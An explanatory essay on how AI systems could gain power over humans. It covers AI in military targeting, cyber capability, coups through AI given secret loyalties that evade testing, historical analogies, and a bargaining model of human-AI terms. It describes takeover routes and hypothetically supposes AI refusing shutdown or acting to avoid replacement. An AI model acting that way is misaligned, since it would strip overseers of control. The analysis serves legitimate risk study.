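Software already helps officers choose targets by searching more images, phone records and other data than human staff could review in time. An officer then approves or rejects each suggestion. Whether this amounts to human control depends on how much the officer can check.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that in the early weeks of the war in Gaza, a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some intelligence officers told the magazine they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. The Israeli army disputed this account, describing the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and saying that analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account was accurate, humans made the final decision but contributed very little to it.

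Air defence gives commanders even less time. In 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen, after the software classified the jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew could have held their fire, but they had only moments to decide whether the computer was wrong. Some ship defences fire automatically once a human has switched them on, because missiles arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot.

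Governments have been more cautious about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. This is somewhat reassuring, but a president would still base that decision on warnings and options that other people or systems had prepared.

Officers who rarely had time to check an AI adviser would probably come to rely on it, as politicians might. Any goals the adviser had could then influence which targets they attacked and which threats they heard about. The main protection is that armies tend to have several sources of information, and officers would soon stop trusting an adviser that was wrong about something visible, such as whether a bridge was still standing.

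### Cyber capability

Cyber capability needs no arms factory or territory, and AI systems are already good at the closely related work of writing and understanding software. It could also help an AI get other things it lacks, including money, computing power and access to weapons. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' computer systems during tests.

In a state's armed forces, political leaders and senior officers authorise major cyber operations, but that authority gives them no control over an agent that breaks into a system without authorisation. The people running the agent can switch it off only after they notice the break-in, and by then it may have copied data or left software behind.

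The force this provides is easy to exaggerate. An hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems that Ukraine's forces and others relied on. The attack was skilful and ideally timed, but it didn't win Russia even the first week of the war. Defenders can disconnect machines and restore them from backups, and hackers can't occupy a city.

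This could change as armies automate. A hacker who gets into the computer of a crewed tank can perhaps stop it but can't make the crew attack their own capital, while one who gets into a thousand robot tanks might be able to send them to attack it. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, lists hacking many military AI systems at once as one way to seize a country. The danger from cyber capability therefore depends heavily on how many weapons can be controlled through their software alone.

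### Why rulers have needed soldiers to cooperate

A ruler who wants to suppress mass protests needs people to drive the vehicles and fire the guns, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed after three days.

Refusal doesn't always work. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other officers led the army into the city. A refusal is more likely to succeed if many soldiers join it, and each soldier has to guess what the others will do.

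Many rulers deliberately weaken their armies because soldiers can turn on them. Beckley describes the usual methods, which include promoting officers for loyalty instead of ability, purging the rest, restricting communication between units and setting the services against one another. These measures make it harder to organise a coup, but they also reduce the army's chances of winning a war. They conflict with the modern system, in which small units have to act on their own initiative.

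So rulers have had to choose, to some extent, between an army that is safe for them and one that fights well. Robot soldiers might remove this trade-off. Drones could fight well while obeying one person completely, and they would never discuss among themselves whether that person had gone too far.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). 80,000 Hours explains the worry by noting that big projects have always needed many people, such as the 130,000 the Manhattan Project employed at its peak. Whoever runs a project on that scale has to convince the staff that it is good, or at least acceptable, whereas a small group with a large AI workforce wouldn't have to convince anyone.

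80,000 Hours describes two ways, apart from hacking, that somebody could gain control of enough military AI for a coup. Developers might openly train the systems to obey the head of state instead of the law. Or someone at an AI company, in the government or in a foreign intelligence service might give the systems a secret loyalty, so that they behaved normally in every test and then followed that person at the decisive moment. These systems could pass on their loyalty if they helped build the next generation.

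Testing might fail to find a secret loyalty, since the system would have a strong incentive to behave well while anyone was watching. There is no public evidence that anyone has put one into a deployed military system. 80,000 Hours accepts that these scenarios sound far-fetched and hopes armies will demand safeguards, but it expects competition between great powers to create pressure to deploy systems before they are ready.

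### How strong is this check?

Soldiers may provide less protection now than the argument implies. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. A plotter therefore wouldn't have to automate the whole army. A modest robot force in the capital might be enough if the human units elsewhere stayed in their barracks.

But coups almost never happen in mature democracies, where they would need the cooperation of many people besides soldiers. A general who took over the parliament building would also need judges, tax officials, broadcasters and power-station engineers to keep working. Robot soldiers could threaten these people but couldn't do their jobs. The danger is greater if AI has replaced most of them too, and much of the argument about states no longer needing their citizens depends on the same condition.

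People would probably also be able to refuse for longer in some jobs than in others. Even an army with no human infantry might rely on people to repair drones, load ammunition and make chips. Those workers could go on strike, but a coup can be over in a day, before a strike has much effect.

Automation could even make the check stronger. Human soldiers have obeyed many criminal orders because they were afraid or angry, or had stopped thinking about what they were doing. A government could in principle build machines that always refused to fire on peaceful protesters and recorded who had given the order. In countries with well-functioning courts, this might be an improvement.

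The thousands of people in a human army refuse orders at different points, so a ruler who gives worse and worse orders loses support gradually. But a million copies of one AI model would tend to all refuse or all obey. The outcome would depend on what the developers trained the model to do, whether anyone could verify it, and who could change it later.

Buying systems from several companies and putting them under separate commands would bring back some of the variety, so a plotter would have to control more than one system. Armies dislike this arrangement because the systems may work together less well. They would be giving up some fighting power for political safety, much as rulers have done when they set their armed services against one another.

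### Who would control the force?

Most of these coup scenarios end with a human in charge and the AI still a tool, however much of the fighting it does. AI would have military power of its own only if it could use weapons to pursue goals its human commanders didn't share, and if they couldn't stop it with acceptable losses.

80,000 Hours notes that some of the same dynamics could allow either misaligned AI systems or the humans who control AI systems to seize power. An AI system's hidden loyalty to a company's chief executive would be hard to detect by testing, as would a hidden goal that nobody intended. Once armies have automated their weapons, either could be enough for a takeover.

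A safeguard against one danger from military AI can make another worse. Training every military system to obey the president without question would, if it worked, keep the systems from following goals of their own, but it would also give the president an army that could never refuse to take part in a coup. Training the systems to refuse illegal orders protects against this misuse, but it requires them to judge what is illegal, and a system with bad judgement or goals of its own might refuse a lawful order to shut down. Requiring several people to approve dangerous orders would help against both dangers, as long as there was time to ask them.

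Control could also pass from a human to AI after a coup. A ruler who had dismissed the army and relied on AI for policing, intelligence and advice would have nobody else to turn to if the systems began to behave strangely. The ruler would hold every formal power in the country but would be in much the same position as the freight company's managers.

However AI systems came to control weapons, they could gain bargaining power without being able to conquer anyone. A few hundred drones around a data centre couldn't defeat an army, but they could make the data centre slow and expensive to seize, so a government might prefer to negotiate. For now, a government could take over an AI company's servers by sending a few police officers with a court order.

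## Which historical shifts of power are used as comparisons, and do they fit?

No AI system has become rich or powerful enough to test these arguments, so people who make them often use historical comparisons. They cite groups that began with little power over their rulers or owners and ended with a lot, or groups that lost the power they had. Most of these comparisons fit AI well in one respect and badly in others, and the one Millidge relies on supports his argument less than he thinks.

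### Landowners and industrialists

Millidge compares the human owners of an AI economy to landed aristocrats at the start of the Industrial Revolution. In Britain, a few thousand families owned most of the farmland, dominated Parliament and supplied many of the army's officers. They also had the large amounts of capital that industry needed. Yet Millidge argues that within a century or two they went from ruling the country to being a minor force at best, and he expects the same to happen to humans.

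He is right that industry made landowners' main asset, farmland, less important. By Thomas Piketty's estimates, it made up more than half of British wealth in 1700 and less than a tenth by 1910. Industrialists had no soldiers, but they controlled the new sources of wealth and employed people in fast-growing towns. In 1846, after years of campaigning led by Manchester manufacturers, a Parliament full of landowners repealed the Corn Laws, the tariffs that kept the price of their grain high.

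But the aristocrats did well for about a hundred years after the first cotton mills opened. Rubinstein (1995), in *The British Aristocracy in Modern Times and Its Influence on British Policy*, writes that the great landowners remained among the richest men in Britain until the First World War. Many profited from industry as landlords, because they owned the coal under their fields or the land other people wanted for docks, railways and houses. The Grosvenor family's land in west London had been almost worthless before it became Mayfair, Pimlico and Chelsea. The first Duke of Westminster, the head of the family, was worth about £14 million when he died in 1899, or roughly £780 million in 1990s money.

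Aristocrats kept political office for almost as long. Of the 103 men who sat in the cabinet between 1830 and 1868, 68 were major landowners. In 1833, 217 members of the House of Commons, about a third, were baronets or the sons of peers. In 1880 there were still 170. The first manufacturer to become a peer did so in 1856, and Rubinstein notes that even he had been to Cambridge and married a bishop's daughter.

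The makeup of the House of Commons changed much more in the 1880s. The Spectator sorted the MPs elected in 1885 by occupation and counted 46 aristocrats and 71 landowners, together about a sixth of the House, while roughly two thirds came from business and the professions. These categories don't match the earlier ones exactly, but the drop is too large for that to explain all of it.

*Franchise Extension and the British Aristocracy* (Berlinski, Dewan and Van Coppenolle, 2014) found that the reform of 1867, which gave the vote to many unskilled workers in towns, had no causal effect on the aristocracy's political role. The study separated the effect of the reform from other differences between constituencies. Its finding is evidence against the obvious explanation that poorer voters had voted the aristocrats out, although the reform of 1884, which brought in rural workers, may have mattered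 more.

Millidge could reply that holding office meant little if the real power had moved elsewhere, and the repeal of the Corn Laws gives him some support. But hereditary peers could still block laws in the House of Lords, and in 1909 they rejected a budget that would have taxed their land. Parliament took away most of that veto two years later.

The evidence on wealth is also awkward for him. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) follows the fortunes of hereditary peers through probate records, which list what people left when they died. Farmland lost almost two thirds of its value from the late nineteenth century as cheap food arrived from abroad, but the average peer's fortune didn't fall in those years, in real terms or relative to the rest of the economy. The serious decline began only with the Second World War, or in the 1920s if peers are grouped by when they inherited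 their titles.

Probate records leave out family land held in settlements, which stopped an heir from selling it, so they miss much of what the fall in land prices damaged. Newcomers also raised the average between the wars. According to Rubinstein, nearly half of the peerages created between 1880 and 1945 went to businessmen, so the aristocracy kept its position partly by admitting the people who were overtaking it.

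Taxes and war probably did more than industry to reduce aristocratic fortunes. The richest 1% of Britons, industrialists included, owned about 70% of personal wealth until 1914 and less than 20% by the early 1980s. Over the same period, the top rate of inheritance tax rose from 8% to 80% before falling again. Aristocrats got poorer roughly in line with other rich people, and the state that taxed them answered to a mass electorate. If AI systems became rich while humans kept the vote, the AI systems would be exposed to similar taxes. In that respect, the case suggests the opposite of Millidge's conclusion.

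In another respect, the comparison with the British aristocracy may be too comforting. Industrialists wanted to join the class they were displacing, so they bought country houses, accepted titles and let their daughters marry dukes. In 1895 the Duke of Marlborough married Consuelo Vanderbilt, whose family gave him $2.5 million in railway stock. Marriages like this gave the old families some of the new wealth, but humans can't marry into the wealth of AI systems. The aristocracy also had about a century to adapt. Humans may have much less time, because an AI economy might double in size every year.

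### Roman slaves and freedmen

Roman slavery is a closer legal precedent for a worker who controls money but can't own it. Roman law treated slaves as property, so whatever a slave earned belonged to the owner. But an owner could set aside a fund, called a *peculium*, for the slave to manage. It might contain cash, a workshop, land or other slaves. Musicus Scurranus, who handled public money in Gaul as a slave of the emperor Tiberius, had at least sixteen slaves of his own, who put up his tombstone.

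Owners allowed this because a slave who hoped to save enough to buy his freedom had a reason to work hard without supervision. The arrangement also limited the owner's risk, since a creditor who had done business with the slave could generally recover only what the *peculium* was worth, unless the owner had authorised the deal or profited from it. This resembles the limited liability that Arbel and colleagues propose for the human owners of A-corps. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has discussed a "digital peculium", a fund from which AI agents would pay for the harm they caused.

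Legally, the owner could take back the whole fund at any time. The slave's only leverage was that the business might be worth less without him. The state's soldiers supported the owner. After the army crushed the revolt that Spartacus led from 73 to 71 BC, it crucified about 6,000 captured rebels along the road to Rome.

Freed Roman slaves could own property outright, although their former owners often kept a claim on their labour and sometimes on their estates. A few became very rich. Narcissus, a freedman and secretary to the emperor Claudius, reportedly had 400 million sesterces, about 400 times the minimum fortune for a senator. All of his power depended on Claudius. When Claudius died in AD 54, the new emperor's mother had Narcissus arrested and driven to his death almost at once.

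So a group can manage a lot of wealth for centuries without threatening the people who own it. This is good evidence that control of money doesn't automatically turn into power. It is weaker evidence that people could still revoke an AI's permission to manage money, because a Roman owner, unlike the freight company's managers, could usually understand what a slave's workshop did and find someone else to run it.

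The motives for allowing savings also differ. Romans gave slaves a *peculium* partly because slaves wanted to be free. A developer that can train an AI to work hard for nothing has no such reason to let it save. Freedmen's children could also be freeborn citizens and hold public office, so a rich freedman's fortune soon belonged to an ordinary Roman family. Nothing similar would happen to an AI's savings.

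### The Mamluks

Slaves who carried weapons could end up in a much stronger position. In the 1240s the sultan of Egypt, as-Salih Ayyub, distrusted his relatives and many of his troops. He bought Turkish boys from the steppes north of the Black Sea, had them trained as cavalry and freed them. These soldiers were called Mamluks, from an Arabic word meaning "owned". His main regiment, of perhaps a thousand men, lived in a fortress on a Nile island next to Cairo. They had no relatives or land in Egypt, so the sultan expected them to be loyal only to him.

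In 1249 Louis IX of France invaded Egypt, and as-Salih died while his army was facing the invaders. The Mamluks played a leading part in defeating the French at Mansura in February 1250, and the Egyptians captured Louis that spring. The new sultan, Turanshah, gave important posts to followers he had brought from abroad and seemed ready to get rid of the Mamluk commanders. In early May some Mamluks killed him. As-Salih's widow reigned for about three months, and then a Mamluk commander named Aybak took the throne. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

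The Mamluks did not need wealth to do this; they became rich afterwards. They were the best troops in the country, they were stationed beside the capital, and nobody there could stop them.

The story of as-Salih and the Mamluks fits military AI uncomfortably well. He wanted soldiers with no interests of their own, much as a government might prefer robots to officers who have families and political opinions. The Mamluks do seem to have been loyal to him, but their loyalty was personal and didn't pass to his heir, Turanshah. Turanshah also threatened to replace them just after they had shown that he couldn't do without them. A government that had automated its army would face a similar problem if it decided to replace the systems after they had become its main defence.

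The comparison is much weaker on motives. The Mamluks were ambitious men who had good reason to think Turanshah would dismiss or kill them. An AI system wouldn't necessarily mind being replaced, and developers can at least try to train it not to.

The Mamluks often fought each other. Sultan Aybak had a rival commander killed in 1254, and his wife had him murdered three years later. Copies of a single AI model might be far more united. The Mamluks also needed Egyptian peasants to feed them, merchants to pay taxes and officials to keep the accounts, whereas AI might do that work itself.

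### The East India Company

The East India Company is the best-known exception to the rule that private wealth is hard to turn into armed force. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. For nearly a century and a half it was mainly a merchant business with fortified trading posts and some guards, but in the 1740s it began to build an army to fight its French rival.

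In 1757 Robert Clive led about 3,000 of the East India Company's men to victory at Plassey over the ruler of Bengal, whose army was more than ten times as large. Clive had conspired with one of the enemy's commanders, who kept his troops out of the fighting, and with rich bankers who wanted a new ruler. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The Company used the taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered more people it could tax. By the early nineteenth century it had around 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

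The East India Company started on trading profits but became a great power by collecting taxes. An AI company that wanted an army would probably also need something like tax revenue, because otherwise it would have to buy weapons with income that competitors could take from it.

In Britain the Company was much weaker. It needed Parliament to renew its charter, the Royal Navy to protect its ships and, often, the government to save it from bankruptcy. *Golden Dolly*, in the London Review of Books, describes a company that went from crisis to crisis and kept such archaic accounts that nobody knew how insolvent it was. The government repeatedly lent it money and guaranteed its dividend because it was too large to be allowed to fail.

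The East India Company was too big to fail, which gave it leverage over the British government, but the government gained leverage too when the Company needed rescue. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and began to regulate how it governed Bengal. A 1784 law put its political decisions under a government board. It lost its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and stopped trading after 1833. When many of its Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, the British government sent troops, and the following year it took over the Company's territory and army.

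A government might find itself in a similar position with an AI company that ran its hospitals and weapons. Distance also made the East India Company's employees hard to supervise. A letter from London to Calcutta could take six months, so the directors sometimes learned about a war after employees had started it. AI systems could create the same problem by acting too quickly for anyone to supervise them, even from the same building.

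Still, the Company conquered India while the Mughal empire was breaking up and local rulers were looking for allies against one another, whereas most data centres are in countries with strong governments. The Company's commanders also had homes, relatives and reputations in Britain, and Parliament could put them on trial. A disobedient AI system might have nothing comparable to lose. Parliament impeached Warren Hastings, the former governor-general, in 1787, although the House of Lords acquitted him eight years later.

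The British state's eventual victory over the East India Company offers little reassurance. The state took 101 years from Plassey to take over completely, and for most Indians the takeover replaced one foreign ruler with another and gave them no more say in how they were governed. Ordinary people might gain just as little if a government nationalised an AI company that had become too powerful.

### Workers after the Black Death

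Workers can also gain power without weapons or savings when they are scarce. Between 1347 and 1351, the Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people. In England, a lord with unharvested fields was often willing to hire workers who had left another lord's estate, so labourers could ask for more. Parliament tried to hold wages at their pre-plague level with the Statute of Labourers in 1351. Landowners and the king controlled the armed force and used it to crush a large revolt in 1381. But the real wages of English labourers roughly doubled by the middle of the fifteenth century, and serfdom had almost disappeared by 1500.

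Further east, lords in Poland, Prussia and Bohemia instead made it harder for peasants to leave and demanded more unpaid work over the next few centuries. Russia's law code of 1649 tied serfs and their descendants to their lords permanently.

The economist Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) that a shortage of workers gives landlords a strong motive to impose serfdom, but that whether they succeed depends on politics. Where there is plenty of free land, a peasant won't work for a landlord for less than he could make on his own farm, so the landlord can't profit from hiring him. The landlord can make money only if the state stops peasants from leaving. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who live without working can't all exist at the same time. He recognised that England was a difficult case for his theory, because labour became scarce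 there and serfdom died out anyway.

The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that the contrast between eastern and western Europe showed that population couldn't be the main explanation, and that the outcome depended on how well peasants were organised. Villages in the west had long defended their common rights against lords, whereas many eastern villages were newer and had weaker institutions. Critics replied that the two regions may not have had the same shock, since the plague may have killed fewer people in Poland than in England, and eastern lords had a growing export market for grain. Even so, the eastern cases are strong evidence that scarcity alone doesn't make workers powerful, because the people they work for may respond with force.

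It is doubtful that AI labour would be scarce. England's population took more than two centuries to recover from the plague, but an AI workforce can be copied as fast as its owners can find chips to run it on. If one very good model did stay scarce, its owner would collect the higher price, because the model couldn't leave for a better employer. In that respect it would be more like a serf in eastern Europe than an English labourer.

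The Black Death is more useful as a reverse comparison for human workers. English labourers gained bargaining power because half the workers they competed with had died. AI adds competitors, so people would lose bargaining power wherever AI can do the same work.

### Horses

Horses did a great deal of work but never had a claim on the proceeds. In 1872, influenza made most of the horses in North America too ill to work. Deliveries stopped in many cities, and when a fire destroyed much of central Boston that November, men had to pull the fire engines. The economy badly needed horses, but they had no bargaining power because a horse can't offer to return to work in exchange for better terms.

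The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, as people stopped needing them. Mohseni uses this fall to argue that a weaker partner is in danger once the stronger one has a replacement for it. He draws a parallel with mitochondria, which supply energy to cells and have survived for a very long time inside much larger partners. But a microbe called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done.

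Writers disagree, often without noticing, about whether the horse stands for AI or for humans. If it stands for AI, the comparison is reassuring, because AI systems could do most of the work in the economy while remaining tools. Their owners could retire old models when better ones arrived, as developers already do. This seems to fit AI without goals of its own, but it fails for a system that can bargain or act to avoid being replaced.

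The economist Wassily Leontief suggested in 1983 that workers might lose their place in production as horses had when tractors arrived. The comparison works reasonably well as an argument about wages, but the number of horses fell because their owners controlled their breeding and chose to raise fewer of them. Humans decide for themselves whether to have children. They can also own shares in the companies that replace them, and vote to tax those companies.

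Mohseni replies that humans might lose this kind of control. He points out that domesticated animals can survive for a long time beside a much stronger partner, but on that partner's terms, and that humans would then be the domesticated ones. Many horses in America today are pets or kept for sport, and some live very comfortably, but people still decide how many there will be. The comparison gives a vivid picture of how things could end for humans, but it doesn't explain how they would lose their property and votes in the first place, since horses never had any.

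### The cases side by side

| Case | What gave the group leverage | Who held armed force | What happened | Main difference from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British industrialists | Control of new wealth and jobs | The state, with many officers from landed families | Landowners stayed rich and powerful for about a century, then declined | Industrialists joined the old elite through titles and marriage |
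| Roman slaves and freedmen | Skill in running businesses | Owners and the state | Some grew rich, but only by permission | Owners could understand the business and take it back |
| Mamluks | They were the best soldiers near the capital | The Mamluks themselves | They took Egypt in 1250 and ruled until 1517 | They were ambitious, divided and dependent on other people's work |
| East India Company | Trade, then taxes and an army | The Company in India, the British state at home | It conquered much of India, and the state took over in 1858 | It expanded where the existing empire was collapsing |
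| Workers after the Black Death | Scarcity and rival employers | Lords and kings | Wages rose in England, but serfdom tightened in the east | AI labour can be copied and can't change employers |
| Horses | None, although people needed them | Their owners | Numbers collapsed when machines replaced them | Some AI systems can bargain, and humans own property |

In the table, groups with their own soldiers seem to take power, while groups without them gain it slowly or keep what they have only with someone else's permission. This is plausible and fits what happened to the Templars and Yukos. But the table has only six cases, chosen because they are interesting, so it can't establish a rule.

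### Groups that never rose

Writers tend to choose comparisons from groups that gained power and overlook similar groups that didn't. Muslim rulers used slave soldiers for about a thousand years, and most of those regiments never took over a state. The Janissaries, an Ottoman corps that began as slave infantry, overthrew several sultans but never replaced the dynasty. In 1826 Sultan Mahmud II, who had spent years securing the loyalty of his artillery, killed thousands of them and abolished the corps. England, and later Britain, chartered many trading companies besides the East India Company. Hardly anyone compares AI to the Levant Company, which traded with the Ottoman Empire for more than two centuries without conquering any of it.

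Gaps in the records make this bias worse. Musicus Scurranus left a tombstone, but most Roman slaves who managed a little money left no record, so nobody can say what fraction of them became free, let alone rich.

A similar problem arises with groups that lost power. People who answer Millidge by saying that the descendants of European nobles are still rich are usually thinking of the British ones, who kept their titles and often their houses. Rubinstein puts the British aristocracy at only about 300 people in 1789, compared with about 250,000 French nobles. Many French nobles lost their land or their lives in the revolution that began that year, and in 1917 the Bolsheviks took the estates of Russia's landowners without compensation. Someone who studied only France and Russia would conclude that an old elite loses everything at once.

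A better test would start with a list of every group that was economically important but had few rights at some date, such as 1700, and trace what happened to each. Arreguin-Toft did something like this for wars between unequal sides. No such list seems to exist for these groups, so claims about how often they take over are guesses.

The list would still be hard to use for prediction. In 1248 the regiment that later killed Turanshah was well trained and obedient to its sultan, as were many regiments that never rebelled. To tell which of them was dangerous, an observer would have had to know how its men would behave after the sultan died.

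## How would growing AI power change the terms humans could get?

Historical comparisons suggest that a group's terms depend on who needs whom and who has the weapons, but they don't show how much a group must be needed to get good terms. Mohseni tries to answer this with a mathematical model in which AI becomes more capable and less dependent on people. In the model, humans stay better off than they were before AI only if AI still needs them enough, they can still do it enough damage, or it cares about them enough.

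Humans and AI bargain over how to divide one unit of resources, which stands for all the land, energy and machines in the world.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| x | Share of the resources that humans get | Bargaining decides it |
| κ | Capability: how much AI achieves for its own goals with each unit of resources | Varies |
| θ | Independence: the fraction of its full output that AI could produce without human cooperation | Varies from 0 to 1 |
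| x̄ | Smallest human share that sustains the labour, institutions and infrastructure AI relies on | 0.1 |
| s | How productive resources are in human hands, compared with 1 before AI | 5 |
| γ | Damage humans could do to AI if bargaining failed, as a fraction of AI's full output | 0 at first |
| α | Alignment: the weight AI puts on human welfare instead of its own goals | 0 at first |

Human welfare in the model is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources humans hold and s is how productive those resources are. Each additional resource therefore adds less to welfare than the one before. Before AI, humans held everything (x = 1) and s was 1, so their welfare was about 0.632. AI raises s, and humans then need only a share of 1/s to be as well off as before. When s is 5, for example, they need a fifth of the resources.

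### What AI would pay for human help

Suppose AI doesn't care about humans at all and they can't harm it. It will give them resources only if it gets something back.

If AI works with humans and leaves them a large enough share x to keep them working, it produces κ(1 − x). If it works alone, it keeps all the resources but produces only κθ. It therefore agrees to a deal only if κ(1 − x) is greater than κθ, which means that x must be less than 1 − θ. Humans need more than 1/s to be better off than before, and they stop being useful if they get less than x̄. A deal that benefits both sides is possible only if

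θ < 1 − max(x̄, 1/s).

In the example, the larger of 0.1 and 0.2 is 0.2, so the limit is θ = 0.8. An AI that could produce 70% of its output alone would give up to 30% of the resources for human help, which is enough because humans need only 20%. An AI that could produce 90% alone would give at most 10%, less than humans need.

Capability, κ, drops out of the condition because it raises what AI can do with humans and what it can do without them in the same proportion. A highly capable AI that couldn't repair its own power supply would still have reason to pay people well, while a much less capable one that could maintain itself would not. Mohseni concludes that people should monitor how much AI depends on humans as well as how capable it is.

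Staying below the limit makes a good deal possible but doesn't guarantee one. If AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it will give humans just enough to keep them working, or their disagreement payoff if that is higher. A share of 0.1 gives humans a welfare of about 0.39, below the 0.632 they started with. This could happen even if AI depended on humans completely.

Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values. A deal that left both sides better off was possible in 62% of them, but an AI with no concern for humans agreed to one in only 37%. The difference came from AI's bargaining power. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't estimates of what is likely to happen.

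If several AI systems bid for human help, their competition would push the human share up towards 1 − θ. No system would offer more than that, because at 1 − θ the winning bidder gains nothing from the deal. Humans could end up with half of everything if θ is 0.5, but with at most 5% if θ is 0.95, however many systems are bidding.

### What humans could threaten

People could also get better terms if they could do damage. If AI would lose a fraction γ of its full output when bargaining broke down, its fallback drops to κ(θ − γ), and it will accept any human share below 1 − θ + γ.

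Suppose θ is 0.95. Humans need a share of more than 0.2, so γ has to be above 0.15, which means they must be able to destroy or block more than 15% of what AI could produce with all the resources. AI would then leave them about a fifth of the resources and produce about 80% of its full output, compared with 95% if humans didn't exist. Mohseni doesn't count this as a mutually beneficial relationship. AI would be sharing resources only to avoid the damage humans could do, and would stop once they could no longer do it.

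He assumes that the threat of sabotage gives humans less leverage as AI improves. Sabotage that cuts AI's output by 15 units is a serious threat when its full output is 100, but a minor one when its full output is 1,000.

That seems right for a fixed amount of damage, such as blowing up one building. It's less convincing for a power cut. A more capable AI gets more done in each data centre, so it loses more when somebody turns off the electricity. γ could stay high as long as humans controlled the power supply, and then fall suddenly when AI got one of its own.

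### Would human work stay valuable?

Many economists would object that AI will always have some use for people. Noah Smith makes the best-known version of this argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, 2024; reposted with clarifications in 2026). He accepts that AI may become better than humans at every task, but argues that people could still have well-paid jobs because of comparative advantage, which means giving up less than others would to do the same task.

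In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power can run an AI doctor for an hour and produce $1,000 of value, while a human doctor produces only $200 in that hour. But the same computing power could run an AI electrical engineer and produce $2,000. Using it for the AI doctor would produce $1,000 less, so it makes sense to leave the medical work to the human, even though the AI is five times as productive at it. Smith argues that this still holds if computing gets cheaper, because a richer society also finds more valuable uses for it.

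Salib and Goldstein apply the idea to an imagined AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers, of which there are infinitely many. It could maintain its own servers better than people can, but computing time spent steering repair robots would be time not spent finding primes. It might therefore hire humans to maintain the servers and pay them with something it can easily produce, such as the formula for a vaccine.

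An AI gains by hiring humans only if it is short of something that humans don't use. An AI that is short of computer chips gains by hiring people, because people can live without chips. But people need energy, so an AI that is short of energy would do better to take their share and repair its servers itself. Salib and Goldstein write that such an AI would have a strong incentive to "let humans starve in the dark."

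In his repost, Smith complains that many readers thought he was promising good jobs, when he had said only that they were possible. He now argues for laws to stop data centres using too much of the land and energy that people need. He also gives a reason to think chips will remain the scarcer input. The cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making chips expensive. This is a fair point about the past, but an AI economy that learned to build chip factories cheaply might run short of energy next. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might then solve the energy shortage too, for example by building fusion reactors.

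Mohseni doesn't dispute that comparative advantage could last, but he replies that it shows only that humans add something to AI's output, so θ is below 1. In the example with θ at 0.95, human work adds 5%, but people need 20% to be as well off as before. A secretary who types more slowly than her boss may still get a job, but the theory doesn't guarantee that her wage will cover her rent.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which computing power can do all valuable work. In the model, wages move towards the value of whatever else people could do with the computing needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

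In the model, labour's share of income can shrink without wages falling. Suppose that all human workers together can do as much as 100 units of computing. Labour's share is then 10% when the economy has 900 units of computing and 1% when it has 9,900. An hour of human work adds as much in the second case as in the first, because output eventually grows in proportion to computing and labour combined. Whether the wage is higher or lower than today's depends on how much computing it takes to replace a person and how valuable that computing is.

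Restrepo is fairly hopeful about this. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that much of today's work may never be automated, because people will want to use computing power for more important problems, such as fusion energy or defence against asteroids.

Together, his result and Mohseni's condition imply that, leaving x̄ aside, a deal can benefit both sides when s(1 − θ) is greater than 1. With s at 5 and θ at 0.95, the product is 0.25, so humans lose. With s at 100 and θ at 0.98, it is 2. Humans would then add only 2% to AI's output but could still be better off than before, as long as they received most of that 2% and it was enough to keep them working. Growth makes human resources more productive, which raises s, but it may also make human help less necessary, which raises θ. The outcome depends on which happens faster, and nobody knows which will.

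People might also keep working mainly for one another. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models traders who care about their long-run income as well as what they get for each dollar. Money a person spends on a much more powerful AI doesn't come back unless the AI buys something in return. With two traders, neither buys from the other in equilibrium unless doing so at least doubles the benefit per dollar. With more traders, in some equilibria the weaker ones buy nothing from the powerful AI and so gain nothing from it. The model isn't realistic, since it has a fixed amount of money and spending habits that never change, but it illustrates how a very capable trading partner can be worth very little to someone who has nothing to sell it.

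### How much would AI have to care?

Once AI can do everything alone (θ = 1) and humans can't harm it (γ = 0), humans can neither offer it anything nor threaten it. They can stay above the pre-AI baseline only if AI cares about them.

Mohseni calculates the minimum amount of care. To bring humans up to their baseline, AI must give up a share 1/s of the resources, which would have produced κ/s towards its own goals. In return, human welfare rises from 0 to 0.632. AI puts a weight of α on human welfare and 1 − α on its own goals, so the sacrifice is worthwhile only if 0.632α is at least (1 − α)κ/s. Rearranged, this gives

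α ≥ (κ/s) / (κ/s + 0.632).

The table shows this minimum when human productivity stays at 5, and when it rises in step with AI's capability.

| AI's capability, κ | Minimum α if s stays at 5 | Minimum α if s rises in step (5, 50, 500) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.76 |

If s stays the same, a more capable AI gives up more of what it wants by sharing, so it must care more. This sets a minimum for α under any bargaining arrangement. If AI has all the bargaining power, the required α rises to about 0.84 at κ = 10 and 0.98 at κ = 100.

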